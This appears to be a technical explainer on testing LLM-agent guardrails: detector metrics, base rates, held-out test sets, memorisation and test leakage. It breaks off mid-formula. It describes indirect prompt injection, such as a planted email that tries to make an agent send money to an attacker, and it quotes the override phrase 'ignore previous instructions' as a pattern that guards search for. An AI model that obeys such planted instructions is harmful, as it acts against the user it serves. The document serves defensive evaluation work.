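# Testing guardrails for LLM agents: held-out sets, generalisation gaps and reproducible safety scores

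## What an agent guardrail does and how it is scored

A guardrail for an LLM agent, or guard for short, is a filter that inspects what the agent reads or is about to do and allows, alters or blocks it. An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) with access to tools such as a mail client, a payment service or a command line. The model proposes a tool call, the surrounding software runs it, and the result enters the model's context (the text it works from) before the next step. The guard is separate from the model, so developers can add one to an existing agent without retraining the model. The guard's detector scores a text or an action as harmful or benign, and the rest of the guard turns that score into a decision.

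Developers publish scores for their guards, and other teams use those scores to choose a guard. A high score may mean that a guard detects danger, or only that it detects the test cases its developers used to build it.

### Where a guard can sit

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the electricity bill in her inbox and pay it. The agent calls the mail tool, reads the messages it returns, calls the bank tool with an account number and an amount, and reports that it has paid. One of the messages is from a stranger and contains an instruction to send money to a different account first.

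In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read on the user's behalf, such as an email, a web page or a calendar entry. The attack works because a language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text, with no formal way to tell them apart. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used benchmark built from such attacks. One of its banking tasks is to pay a bill from a file, and one of its attacker goals is to make the agent send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

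A guard can check this task at four places.

A guard can check **the user's request**, which in this example is "find the electricity bill and pay it". This can stop a user who asks for something harmful, but it can't catch the planted email, because the request itself is harmless.

**Tool outputs.** A guard on tool outputs screens them before they reach the agent. Usually, the system either removes a flagged output or pauses the task until a human has looked at it (Liu, 2026, *Passing the Test You Trained On*). A fair test has to show the guard the whole output, such as a full email. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of released injection detectors, points out that scoring a guard on the malicious sentence alone measures something else.

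A guard on **proposed tool calls** examines the bank transfer before it runs. The guard in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) receives the agent's plan, the proposed call and its arguments, then passes the call, blocks it, or returns corrective feedback the agent can use to try again. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists what such a check can cover, including whether the user intended the action and whether sensitive fields come from a trusted source. The transfer would fail the trusted-source check if its account number came from a stranger's email.

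Some guardrails judge the whole record of an agent's steps. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) argues for this because steps that are harmless on their own, such as reading mail and paying a bill, can be harmful in how they connect. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) runs its guard just before the agent's final reply, because checking after each of dozens or hundreds of calls would slow the agent noticeably. By then, however, any payment the agent made has already gone through. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, study detectors that score only finished sessions and send the suspicious ones to an analyst.

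The correct verdict on the same case can depend on where the guardrail is placed. *StepGuard* (2026) distinguishes the presence of a risk from unsafe behaviour, so an agent that reads a planted email and ignores it has behaved safely. A guardrail that checks tool outputs should flag the email, but one that checks the full session record should pass the session. Scores from guardrails in different places are therefore not directly comparable.

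Many systems run checks at several points. *MAS-Guard* (2026) has separate checks for user turns, tool results and any call that changes something. Auto mode, a permission setting in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has two layers, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A probe scans tool outputs and attaches a warning to suspicious ones. A classifier then examines proposed actions, using only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls as input. Anthropic removes the tool outputs and the agent's own prose so that neither can lead the classifier to approve an action. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions now start in auto mode by default on every plan.

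### Kinds of guard

The simplest guards are pattern rules. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses regular expressions (search patterns for text) to find phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Rules can also cover actions. The same system gives a call that deletes a database a risk score of 0.95 based on the tool's name alone. Rules are fast and anyone can see why one fired, but they miss paraphrases.

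Small trained classifiers learn from labelled examples and return a probability that a text is an attack. Of the fifteen that Liu tested, all but one have between 68 million and 596 million parameters, small enough to run on every tool output. Some classifiers were designed for content moderation rather than for checking actions. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of Llama Guard, Meta's moderation model, whose verdict on a command that erases a whole disk depends on the surrounding text, even though the command is dangerous because it cannot be undone.

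An LLM judge is a general-purpose model prompted to give a verdict. Liu gave each judge the user's request and one tool output, and asked whether the output was an attempt to steer the assistant into actions outside that request. A judge can use the task's context, which most small classifiers don't receive, but it costs more per check and its verdict depends on how the developer words the question.

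Hybrid guardrails run their more compute-intensive check only on the cases that need it. In the system of Lin and colleagues, a rule engine gives each proposed call a risk score between 0 and 1. The system allows low-scoring calls, blocks high-scoring ones and sends those in between to an LLM judge. If the judge is uncertain, a further prompt checks whether the user's intent or an injection more likely caused the call. Anthropic's classifier works in a similar way. It skips read-only tools and edits inside the project folder, runs a fast yes-or-no filter on everything else, and applies slower, step-by-step reasoning only to what the filter flags. Other frameworks run different detectors side by side. According to *guardscope* (2026), LlamaFirewall, for example, combines a jailbreak detector, a check of the agent's actions against its stated goal, and a code scanner.

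A hybrid guardrail can overfit its test cases in more ways than a single classifier can. Developers adjust its rules, training data, prompts and thresholds, and each adjustment can fit the particular cases they are looking at.

### Recall and false positives

Most scores come from four counts. Take an invented test of 1,000 tool outputs, of which 200 contain an injection:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
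|---|---|---|---|
| Injected outputs | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Benign outputs | 16 | 784 | 800 |

Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful cases that the guard flags, here 190 of 200, or 95%. The other 5% is the false-negative rate. The false-positive rate is the share of benign cases that the guard flags, here 16 of 800, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 190 of 206, or 92%. Many papers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.94.

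A detector usually returns a score, and the guard flags every case whose score reaches a threshold the developer has chosen. Recall and the false-positive rate hold only for that threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. A guard that flags everything has a recall of 100%, so recall means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

Liu's measurements of PIGuard, a small classifier from 2025, show how much a guard's recall can depend on its threshold. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught nearly three quarters of the injected tool outputs in a test set built from AgentDojo, but it also flagged 20% of the benign ones. When Liu set the threshold so that only 1% of benign outputs were flagged, PIGuard caught 2.1% of the injections. This second figure, recall at 1% false positives, lets readers compare guards at the same false-positive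 rate. One of the benign outputs that PIGuard flagged was a bank tool's confirmation reading "Password updated.", which received the maximum score of 1.00.

Anthropic's deployed two-stage classifier shows the same trade-off between false positives and misses. The fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by employees and missed 6.6% of a set of dangerous actions from real sessions. Adding the reasoning stage cut false positives to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic reported these figures itself, and the dangerous set has only 52 actions, so 17% is about nine misses.

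Another common summary, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), covers all thresholds at once. It is the probability that a random harmful case gets a higher score than a random benign one. An AUROC of 1.0 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC does not measure how the guard performs at the specific threshold a deployment will use.

### When attacks are rare

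One output in five was an attack in the invented test above, but real traffic is mostly harmless. Suppose the same guard, with the same 95% recall and 2% false positive rate, checks 10,000 tool outputs, of which 10 contain an injection. It flags 9.5 of the 10 on average, along with 2% of the other 9,990, which is about 200. Because attacks are rarer here, fewer than one alarm in twenty is real.

In general, if a share π of all cases is harmful,

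precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate).

With π at 0.2 this gives 92%, and with π at 0.001 it gives 4.5%. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors on records of agent sessions. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but at a 2% attack rate its precision was only 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Precision also varied from 0.039 to 0.117 with the share of hard benign cases (harmless ones that resemble attacks). In the eleven published evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. A precision or F1 figure from such a test applies to a deployment only if attacks are equally common there.

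### Attack success and task completion

Recall measures only the detector, so researchers also run the whole system to see what happens to the agent, which is what users care about. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve their aim with the guard in place, so lower is better. Task completion is the share of user tasks that the agent finishes correctly. Debenedetti and colleagues measure it both without attacks ("benign utility") and with them ("utility under attack"). Under attack, a task counts only if the agent finishes it correctly and the attack has no side effects.

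A guard can achieve a low attack success rate by interfering with the agent's legitimate work. When Debenedetti and colleagues put an injection detector behind the agent's tools, attack success fell to 8%, but the detector raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports a more extreme case with a newer model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro. A fixed attack succeeded less than 10% of the time without a guard. PIGuard cut that to 0.0%, but task completion without any attack dropped from 89.5% to 54.4%.

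False positives add up over a task, because one blocked output can stop it. On attack-free AgentDojo tasks, Liu found that PIGuard flagged 29.5% of tool outputs, which would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. The harm from a false alarm depends on what the guard does next. AgentDojo's detector aborts the run. Anthropic's classifier returns a refusal with a reason and lets the agent try another approach, so a false alarm typically leads to one retry.

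An attack can also fail because the model ignored it, not because the guard caught it, so the attack success rate alone doesn't measure the guard's effect. For this reason, *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) scores detectors in isolation. A test of the whole agent needs a run without a guard for comparison. *Jev-Guard* (2026) compared a fast permission check with an LLM judge and recorded no successful attacks with either. No attacks succeeded without a guard either, so the results don't show that either guard stopped an attack. The agent completed 51 of 64 normal tasks with the fast check and 57 with the judge.

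### Development scores and held-out scores

All of these metrics depend on which cases go into the test. The development set contains the cases that the guard's builders could see while they wrote rules, trained a classifier or chose a threshold. The held-out set contains cases they did not see until the guard was frozen, meaning that its code, prompts, model version and threshold were fixed. If the builders publish a hash (a short fingerprint of the files that changes if anyone edits them) before the test, others can check that the files stayed the same.

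AgentDojo shows why the separation matters. Its 629 security cases combine 97 user tasks with 27 attacker goals, but its standard attack wraps every goal in the same message, which opens by announcing an important message from the user to the model. A one-line rule that searched for this opening, ignoring line breaks, would flag every injected text and almost no ordinary email. A detector that could recognise when a document contains commands aimed at the agent would also flag every injected text. The two would get the same score on these cases, and no calculation based on that score could tell them apart.

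A memorised detector relies on surface features of its development cases, such as their wording, and stops working when those features change. This can happen unintentionally, because training rewards any feature that separates harmful from benign examples, and a repeated phrase is easy to find. Abbasi and colleagues trained and tested one type of detector on AgentDojo sessions and got an AUROC of 0.996. After training on AgentDrift, a synthetic benchmark, none of their detectors did better than chance on AgentDojo. They found that fixed attack strings and generator templates were enough to separate the classes within each benchmark. The benchmarks also differ in their tools, record style and label meanings, so memorised strings may not explain the whole drop.

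Memorisation can also cause false alarms on harmless text. Shire and Kim report a detector that had an F1 above 0.98 on held-out data but flagged about a third of a set of harmless, security-related texts from public collections. They chose those texts to provoke false alarms, so the result does not estimate the rate in everyday traffic. But their held-out data, which came from the same distribution as the training data, did not reveal the problem. How much a held-out set reveals depends on how new its cases are, which can range from a fresh random draw to an unfamiliar kind of attack.

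The generalisation delta is the development score minus the held-out score, for any score where higher is better. Suppose two guards, one of them a keyword list, each catch 95% of the attacks in the development set at the same false-positive rate. If the keyword list catches 15% of held-out attacks and the other guard catches 92%, their deltas are 80 points and 3 points. For attack success rate, where lower is better, the subtraction is reversed, so a rise from 5% in development to 30% on held-out cases is a delta of 25 points. Deltas measured on small test sets have a wide margin of error. The held-out score also needs to be reported with the delta, because a poor guard that catches 30% of attacks in both sets has a delta of zero.

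## Building held-out test cases: new seeds, new words, new attack families

Developers usually generate a guard's test cases with a program. They write sentence patterns and word lists, which the program combines into hundreds or thousands of cases. The same program can produce a held-out set in seconds, but the new cases may be so similar to the development cases that a detector can still pass by having memorised the old ones.

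### A simple case generator

The generator below makes test cases for a guard that checks an agent's proposed actions. Each case pairs a user's request with an action the agent is about to take.

```
make_case(seed, families, banks):
    rng      = random number generator started from seed
    family   = rng.choose(families)
    template = rng.choose(family.templates)
    for each slot in template:
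        value[slot] = rng.choose(banks[slot])
    action   = template with its slots filled
    label    = rng.choose(harmful, benign)
    request  = family.write_request(value, label)
    return request, action, label, family, template, value
```

The seed is an integer that fixes every random choice the generator makes, so the same seed always gives the same case. A family is a group of cases that share one attack mechanism, such as sending data to the wrong person. The word also covers cases that descend from one source example, such as paraphrases of a single real attack. A template is a sentence with gaps, called slots. The generator fills each slot from a synonym bank, which is a list of interchangeable words.

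The template "{verb} the {object} to {recipient}" becomes the action "Forward the payroll file to Dana" when its slots are filled with "forward", "payroll file" and "Dana". In the last step, the generator writes two user requests for each action, one that authorises it and one that does not. The action's label depends on the request. Forwarding the file to Dana is benign if the user asked the agent to share it with her, but harmful if the user asked the agent to share it with Omar.

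*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a paper on injection detectors, describes a generator of this type. Running its script with seed 42 reproduces a test corpus of 50 business documents byte for byte. The corpus replaced an earlier test on which the detectors had a perfect F1 of 1.000, because whoever built that test already knew what the detectors measured. Thirty of the documents contain injections, which come from eight paraphrased templates across five families, so the corpus tests closer to eight different wordings than thirty.

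Generated cases also need their labels checked. In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained a detector on AgentDrift, their own synthetic benchmark of agent sessions, and read every error it made on the test set. In nine of the twelve attacks it missed, the tool output that supposedly carried the injection contained no legible instruction, so the generator was probably at fault. Ant Group's guard *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) comes with a benchmark labelled by seven language models. The benchmark includes only cases where at least four of the seven agreed on the label.

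### What can be new about a held-out case

A held-out case can differ from the development cases only in its seed, or also in its words, templates, attack family, or tools and data source.

| New in the held-out set | Memorisation it exposes | Memorisation it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Stored copies of whole cases, if the new seeds really give new cases | Trigger words, sentence patterns and anything else the generator reuses |
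| Synonym bank | Lists of trigger words | Sentence patterns, formatting, and names or addresses from the other banks |
| Templates | Fixed phrases and formatting | Rules that fit only one attack mechanism |
| Families | Rules that fit only one attack mechanism | Quirks of the generator and of the simulated tools |
| Tools or data sources | Tool names, record formats and one generator's quirks | Regularities that all the sources share |

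It helps to make these changes one at a time. If the builders replace the verbs, the templates and the attack family all at once and the score falls, they can't tell which change caused the drop.

Changing everything at once makes sense when the aim is to rule out explanations for a success. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. They trained the probes while the model was judging whether an action was allowed, and tested them while it was choosing an action. To stop the probes from relying on wording, they removed the words ALLOW and BLOCK, used different templates for judging and acting, and varied the names, tool aliases and paraphrases between training and test. They also held out one of the four scenario families in each of three domains. This design could not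 have shown why the probes failed if they had, but they still ranked actions with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.88, depending on the model. Those figures come from the best of many layers, chosen after seeing the results, and the held-out set had only 30 scenarios.

### Why new seeds may repeat old cases

Suppose the misdirected-data family has 5 templates, 4 verbs, 6 objects and 5 recipients, which combine into 600 distinct harmful cases. The builders draw 1,000 harmful cases at random for development. Later, they test the frozen guard on harmful cases generated from unused seeds.

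A single draw misses any particular case with probability 599/600, so all 1,000 draws miss it with probability (599/600)^1000, or about 0.19. The development set therefore covers about 81% of the possible cases, or 487 of the 600. A draw from an unused seed is equally likely to be any of the 600, so it has about an 81% chance of exactly repeating a development case.

For N distinct cases and n uniform development draws, the expected share of repeats is

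1 − (1 − 1/N)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−n/N).

A detector that simply stored the development cases in a table and flagged exact matches would catch about 81% of the "held-out" attacks and raise no false alarms, without recognising anything about danger. Out of 1,000 held-out draws, about 189 would not appear in the development set, but many of these repeat one another, leaving only about 92 different cases. Keeping the seeds private would not help, since anyone with the generator could list all 600 cases. For only 1% of held-out draws to repeat a development case after 1,000 development draws, the generator would need about 100,000 distinct cases.

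The minimum remedy is to remove duplicates by content instead of by seed. The builders put each case into a standard form (same capitalisation, spacing and punctuation), compute its hash, and drop every held-out case whose hash also occurs in the development set. In this example, at most about 113 harmful cases would remain, and all of them would still be new combinations of words and templates that the builders had already seen.

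A more thorough remedy is for the builders to divide the templates and synonym banks between development and held-out use before generating any cases, fix that division, and run the generator separately on each part. No held-out case can then repeat a development case, but most of the possible combinations are lost. If the builders split the 5 templates 3 to 2, the verbs 2 to 2, the objects 3 to 3 and the recipients 3 to 2, they get 54 development cases and 24 held-out cases. The other 522 combinations mix ingredients from both sides. These are useful for diagnosis (a new verb in an old template, for instance), but they don't belong in either set. A generator split this way needs much longer banks from the start.

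An exact hash does not catch near copies, such as two texts that differ by one word. Murtaza, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Synthetic Data Hurts*, generated training tasks for a system that picks skills (short written procedures) for an agent. They compared the first 200 characters of each generated task with every real task. They rejected a task if the Jaccard overlap (shared elements divided by distinct elements across the two texts) reached 0.70, and generated another, up to three times. They lost 103 of the 1,772 planned tasks this way. The filter checks only the openings, so a copied ending could still get through.

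Separating training seeds from test seeds has a precedent in reinforcement learning. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 game-like environments. A random seed determines each level, including its layout, appearance and starting positions (*Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, 2023). Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 500 levels, or 200 in the easier setting, and testing on the full distribution of levels.

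Cobbe and colleagues' agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalisation gap. In a separate experiment, the agents trained on levels in a fixed order. They became competent at the first several levels in most games, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

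Procgen has a nearly unlimited supply of levels, so a level drawn at random for testing will almost never be one from training. The 600-case generator lacks such a supply. But Procgen's training and test levels share the same game rules and pool of images, so a good score on new levels shows only that an agent can handle new arrangements of familiar parts. Testing a guard on new seeds can show no more than this.

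### New words and new sentences

Researchers tested language models with templates and word lists well before agents had guards. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing specific behaviours. They argued that ordinary held-out sets often contain the same biases as the training data, and so overestimate how well a model will do in practice. A CheckList user writes a template such as "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." and a list of fillers for each slot. The tool then produces every combination, which avoids the repeats of random draws.

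The tool also helps lengthen the lists. A language model proposes words that fit the gap, and the user keeps the suitable ones. WordNet, a database of word meanings, can narrow the proposals to synonyms. This matters because two words can be synonyms in one sentence but not in another, and a bad substitution can change the correct label.

One type of CheckList test changes the wording of an input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer, then counts how often the model's answer changes. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on two models that judge whether two questions mean the same thing. Both were about 91% accurate on the usual benchmark, but they failed about 13% of the time when the researchers replaced words in real question pairs with synonyms. On simple template questions that differed only by a synonym ("How can I become more vocal?" and "How can I become more outspoken?"), one model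 failed 23% of the time and the other 39%.

The same kind of substitution works for a guard. In the misdirected-data family, the development bank has the verbs "send", "forward", "email" and "post", and the held-out bank has "transmit", "relay", "dispatch" and "upload". The two banks must not share a word even in different forms, so "sending" can't appear in the held-out bank. Word frequency is a confounder, because "transmit" and "dispatch" are rarer than "send" in everyday writing, and a guard might do worse on them for that reason alone. To control for this, the builders can divide all eight verbs between the banks at random and repeat the experiment with several different divisions.

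A detector may have learned a template such as "Before you finish, ... to ..." instead of any particular verb, so it may still recognise an attack when only the words filling the template are new. Testing for this requires new templates. Builders often ask a language model to paraphrase the old ones, but paraphrases can stay close to their source. Shire and Kim had a model write three paraphrases of each real attack for two attack types that were short of examples. These paraphrases make up 38.7% of the injections in their test set. They warn that the two attack types vary less in wording than attacks from outside sources, so the test may under-represent the variety of real attacks. All the paraphrases of one attack also have to go on the same side of the split, or the held-out set will contain rewordings of development cases.

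### An example with two detectors

An invented example shows how the different tests can distinguish between two detectors that check proposed actions. Detector A flags any action that contains "send", "forward", "email" or "post". Detector B looks up the recipient and flags the action if the user's request did not authorise that person. The development attacks all belong to the misdirected-data family. For now, the benign cases are ordinary read-only tasks, such as summarising a report or checking a calendar, and neither detector flags any of them.

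The builders freeze both detectors and run three held-out tests. The first uses new seeds, with duplicates removed. The second uses the same templates with the new verb bank. The third uses an attack family that neither detector's builders had seen, in which the agent proposes deleting files the user wanted to keep.

| Test | Recall of A | Recall of B |
|---|---|---|
| Development set | 100% | 100% |
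| Unused seeds, old words | 100% | 100% |
| New verb bank | 0% | 100% |
| File-deletion family | 0% | 0% |

Detectors A and B do equally well on unused seeds, so that test alone gives no reason to prefer either. A fails on new verbs because it only matches a list of words. B checks the recipient instead of the verb, so it passes with new verbs but fails on deletions, which have no recipient.

B's failure does not make it a bad detector. Its check works for the mechanism its builders had in mind, and an organisation worried about leaked data might want exactly that. But the results only support a claim that B detects data going to unauthorised recipients, not the broader claim that it detects dangerous actions.

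Real detectors use checks like B's. Pinjari and Saint-Germain's detector receives the text of each step and features that record whether the action's recipient is outside the user's known contacts and organisation. These features contain no names, so the detector can't use them to memorise particular people. The researchers also split the data so that no task template appeared in both the training and test sets, and the detector had an F1 of 0.983 on that split.

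Separating the templates left shortcuts in other parts of the generator. The identities in the benchmark's simulated worlds follow a regular pattern, and a simple lookup that exploits it classifies sessions with 86% accuracy. Pinjari and Saint-Germain point out that this doesn't affect the nameless features, but the detector also reads the text, which contains names, so its score of 0.983 may partly depend on the identities.

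### Holding out a whole family

A test on new attack families depends on how its builders define a family. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) evaluates AdvGuard, which detects attempts to make a model reveal its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Each round of the experiment excludes one of four attack families from training and validation and uses it only for testing. AdvGuard's average recall on the unseen families was 99.98%, with no false positives.

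That is a stronger test than new seeds or new wording, but two features of the design limit what the result means. All four families try to obtain the system prompt, so a detector that learned to recognise such requests could pass all four rounds. An attack with a different goal would be a greater change. The benign prompts all came from one pool, split at random into training, validation and test parts, so the harmless test prompts were of a kind the detector had already seen. The false-positive rate was zero on that pool but could be higher on another.

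The builders of a guard can make a family split more demanding by grouping attacks by what they do, such as leaking data, deleting files or spending money. They need enough groups to hold some out and still have a useful development set. With only three or four groups, the result depends heavily on which one they hold out, so it is better to hold out each in turn.

### Hard benign cases

The benign cases in the invented example were all read-only tasks. None contained a verb from Detector A's list, so A could tell them from the harmful cases by vocabulary alone. The generator at the start of this section would have revealed this weakness, because it builds benign and harmful cases from the same templates and banks and changes only whether the user authorised the recipient. On those cases, Detector B correctly classifies "Forward the payroll file to Dana" both when the user asked for it and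 when they didn't. A flags it either way, so its recall and false-positive rate are both 100%.

Hard benign cases like these belong in both the development set and the held-out set. If harmful and benign cases differ in some irrelevant way in both sets, a detector can rely on that difference and still score well on the held-out set. Every synonym bank needs the same treatment as the verbs. If Dana appears only as the wrong recipient, a detector can succeed by memorising her name.

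*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) tests released prompt guards and models trained to resist injection. It adds words associated with attacks to safe inputs and measures how much more often the systems reject them.

The most detailed evidence on hard benign cases comes from *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026), which studies linear probes that flag tool outputs containing an injection. Such probes are usually trained on recorded runs of an agent under attack. The positive examples are the moments when the agent has just read the injected text, and the negative examples are all other moments in the same runs. Positives and negatives therefore differ in how far the conversation has gone and how much text the agent has just read, as well as in the injection.

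Kale and Vishwanath built a baseline from seven numbers, four for the position in the conversation and three for text lengths. It used neither the model's activations nor the content of any text. On held-out tasks in familiar applications, its AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, close to the probes' 0.97 to 1.00. They then trained it on two of AgentDojo's four simulated applications, which include banking and Slack, and tested it on the other two. Its AUROC was still 0.91 to 0.96, although none of the test applications' tools, data or tasks had appeared in training. The shortcut still worked because AgentDojo places its injections at predictable moments in all four applications, and an injection usually makes the tool output longer.

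Three types of benign case revealed the problem:

- A clean twin is the same moment in the same task, without the injection.
- A look-alike has the attack's formatting, but a harmless notice in place of the attacker's request.
- A harmless instruction is a sentence meant for a human reader, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop.

At the default threshold, and in familiar applications, the standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins, 98% of the look-alikes and 90% of the harmless instructions across six models. After Kale and Vishwanath added clean runs, look-alikes and attacks stripped of their formatting to the training data, the rates fell to 17%, 11% and 33%. No probe had trained on harmless instructions, so the improvement seems to have extended somewhat beyond the added cases. These false alarm rates are still high for a filter that would run on every tool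 output.

Each type of benign case mainly removed the shortcut it was designed for. In a comparison that added one component at a time, the probes still flagged 89% of look-alikes when given only clean twins, and 37% of clean twins when given only look-alikes. With both, they flagged 9% of look-alikes and 16% of clean twins. Builders therefore need to list the irrelevant features that might separate their harmful cases from their benign ones, and make benign cases for each.

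In new applications, the improved probes caught only 58% of attacks without special formatting, while the standard probes caught 95%. But the standard probes also flagged 70% of clean twins, compared with 6% for the improved probes, so part of their high recall came from flagging nearly everything at that point in the conversation. The improved probes ranked these plain attacks above their clean twins more reliably (an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78), so some of their misses came from a threshold that didn't suit the new applications.

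Kale and Vishwanath also wrote 80 look-alike notices and 80 instructions, all harmless, and split each pool into separate training and test halves before use. AgentDojo uses one attacker account in each application, so the same account number or email address appears in both training and test cases for familiar applications, and a probe might recognise it. The test on new applications shares none of these strings with training, and the improved probes still ranked attacks above their clean twins with a median AUROC of 0.92.

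### When test content leaks into the guard

A careful split can still fail if someone who has seen the held-out cases writes part of the guard. This can happen without intent to cheat, as in a project outside security. In *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, Lee (2026) built an agent that answers business questions by querying a database. When a question is ambiguous, the agent should ask what the user means. It decides this partly by using a synonym lexicon that Lee wrote by hand, much as a guard's builder might write a list of suspicious phrases.

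Lee's benchmark has 400 tasks, with 240 for development, 80 for validation and 80 for the final test. Each template family appears in only one of these sets. While investigating label disagreements, Lee discovered that five phrases in the lexicon matched no development or validation tasks but matched 16 test tasks, which were all the ambiguous tasks in the test set. The phrases could only have come from the test tasks.

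Lee removed the five phrases before running the test. The agent then got 43 of the 80 tasks right (54%), including 4 of the 16 ambiguous questions. Lee expected it to get the ambiguous questions right with the phrases in place. Getting all 16 right would have raised the total to 55 (69%), a gain of 15 points.

Removing the phrases did not make the test set clean again, because Lee had seen test content during development and it may have influenced other choices, such as which mechanisms to build. Lee therefore describes the result as a frozen evaluation with prior exposure to the test, not a clean confirmation.

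Lee also added an automatic check that fails if any lexicon phrase matches only test questions. The same check can cover a guard's keywords, regular expressions and prompt examples, by counting each one's matches in the development and held-out sets. Any that match only held-out cases deserve an explanation. Whoever keeps the held-out set should run the check, so that the guard's builders don't have to open it. A clean result can't rule out leakage, because someone who has read the test can write a general rule that also matches development cases.

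The split by families left the agent's main method for detecting ambiguity untested. That method is to notice when a term matches two definitions, as when "revenue" could mean either of two measures. All the families with such terms ended up in the development and validation sets. The test set's ambiguous questions came from just two families, and both used terms with no definition. Lee found this after freezing the split, and reported it instead of drawing a new split.

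With few families, a random split can easily put every family that tests a particular mechanism on the same side. Before freezing the split, the builders can list the mechanisms the guard depends on and check that each has at least one family on each side. A guard with a recipient check, a command filter and a spending limit needs held-out cases for all three, plus any attack types that none of them was designed to stop. Lee held out each development family in turn for one component of the agent, a model that estimated how likely an answer was to be right. A random split of individual tasks gave an estimate about five times more optimistic.

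### Separate templates for training and evaluation

*SingGuard-NSFA* shows how a larger project can keep its training data and its benchmark apart. To create the training data, Ant Group's team prompted 74 open language models with definitions of 185 types of risk. For each risk, a model wrote pairs of texts, one risky and one harmless, that shared surface features. The team generated the evaluation data through the same steps, but with different prompt templates and descriptions of the risk scenarios.

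They then removed every evaluation case that was too similar to a training case, using MinHash, which finds near-duplicate texts by comparing short numerical signatures. Using different templates for the two sets also makes shared phrasing less likely. But the sets still share the list of risks and most of the production process, so a good score mainly shows that the guard can handle new wordings of known risks.

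To test the guard on less familiar material, the team adapted cases from five public benchmarks, including AgentDojo. These benchmarks have their own risk categories and construction methods. The largest version, with 9 billion parameters, had an F1 of 96.95% on the team's own set of user requests and 91.29% on the adapted cases. Recall fell only slightly, from 98.6% to 97.6%, while precision fell from 95.3% to 85.8%.

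False alarms rose more than these figures suggest, because harmful cases made up 46% of the team's own set and 67% of the adapted one, and a higher share of harmful cases would normally raise precision. The published precision, recall and case counts imply a false-positive rate of about 4% on the team's own set and about 33% on the adapted cases. Some of this increase may arise because the adapted cases, which the team cut from longer sessions and translated into many languages, are harder to label correctly. Still, the team's own set had not revealed how often the guard would flag harmless text from other sources, even though the team had separated templates and removed near copies.

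Scores on generated and real data can move in opposite directions, so testing only on generated tasks can be misleading. Murtaza and colleagues trained their skill-retrieval model mostly on generated tasks and measured its recall, the share of suitable skills that appeared in its top ten suggestions. On generated tasks involving skills held out from training, recall rose from 0.53 to 0.58. On real tasks, it fell from 0.55 to 0.51 on one benchmark and from 0.85 to 0.65 on another. The real test sets had only 21 and 10 tasks, so the size of each drop is very uncertain.

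## What a gap between development and held-out scores proves

Suppose a guard catches 98 of 100 attacks in the development set and 71 of 100 in the held-out set, a generalisation delta of 27 points. This doesn't prove that the guard memorised the development cases, because harder held-out cases, a threshold that doesn't suit them, or chance can produce the same delta.

### Four causes of a delta

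A detector that has memorised wording loses recall when the wording changes, as Detector A did with the new verbs. Recall can also fall because the held-out cases are harder for every guard. If the development attacks are short, blunt commands and the held-out ones are buried in long emails, recall will probably fall even for a guard that has memorised nothing. An easier held-out set raises recall and can hide memorisation.

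A threshold can fail to transfer even when the detector ranks attacks above benign cases as well as before. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and most development attacks score about 0.90. If the held-out documents are longer and every score drops by 0.15, most attacks fall below the threshold, although the AUROC hasn't changed. Kale and Vishwanath's improved probes missed some attacks because the threshold didn't transfer.

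Builders can check how much of the gap comes from the threshold by finding the threshold that gives the development false-positive rate on held-out benign cases, then recomputing held-out recall at that threshold. If recall rises from 71% to 92%, the threshold accounts for 21 points of the 27-point gap. The score to report is still 71%, because a deployed guard uses the threshold its builders chose during development.

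Chance affects the gap because each set is only a sample of the attacks it represents. Another 100 attacks of the same kinds would give a somewhat different score.

Real gaps often have more than one of these causes. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, tuned an LLM judge that rates code quality until it matched human ratings on 80% of 15 code directories. On the full set of 54, which included the tuning cases, agreement was 51.9%. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, but part of it may come from the switch from human to model labels, because engineers had rated only the 15 tuning cases and a model calibrated on their ratings had labelled the other 39.

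Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split a drop in score into three parts. For a guard, the split is

development score − held-out score = (development score − D) + (D − H) + (H − held-out score).

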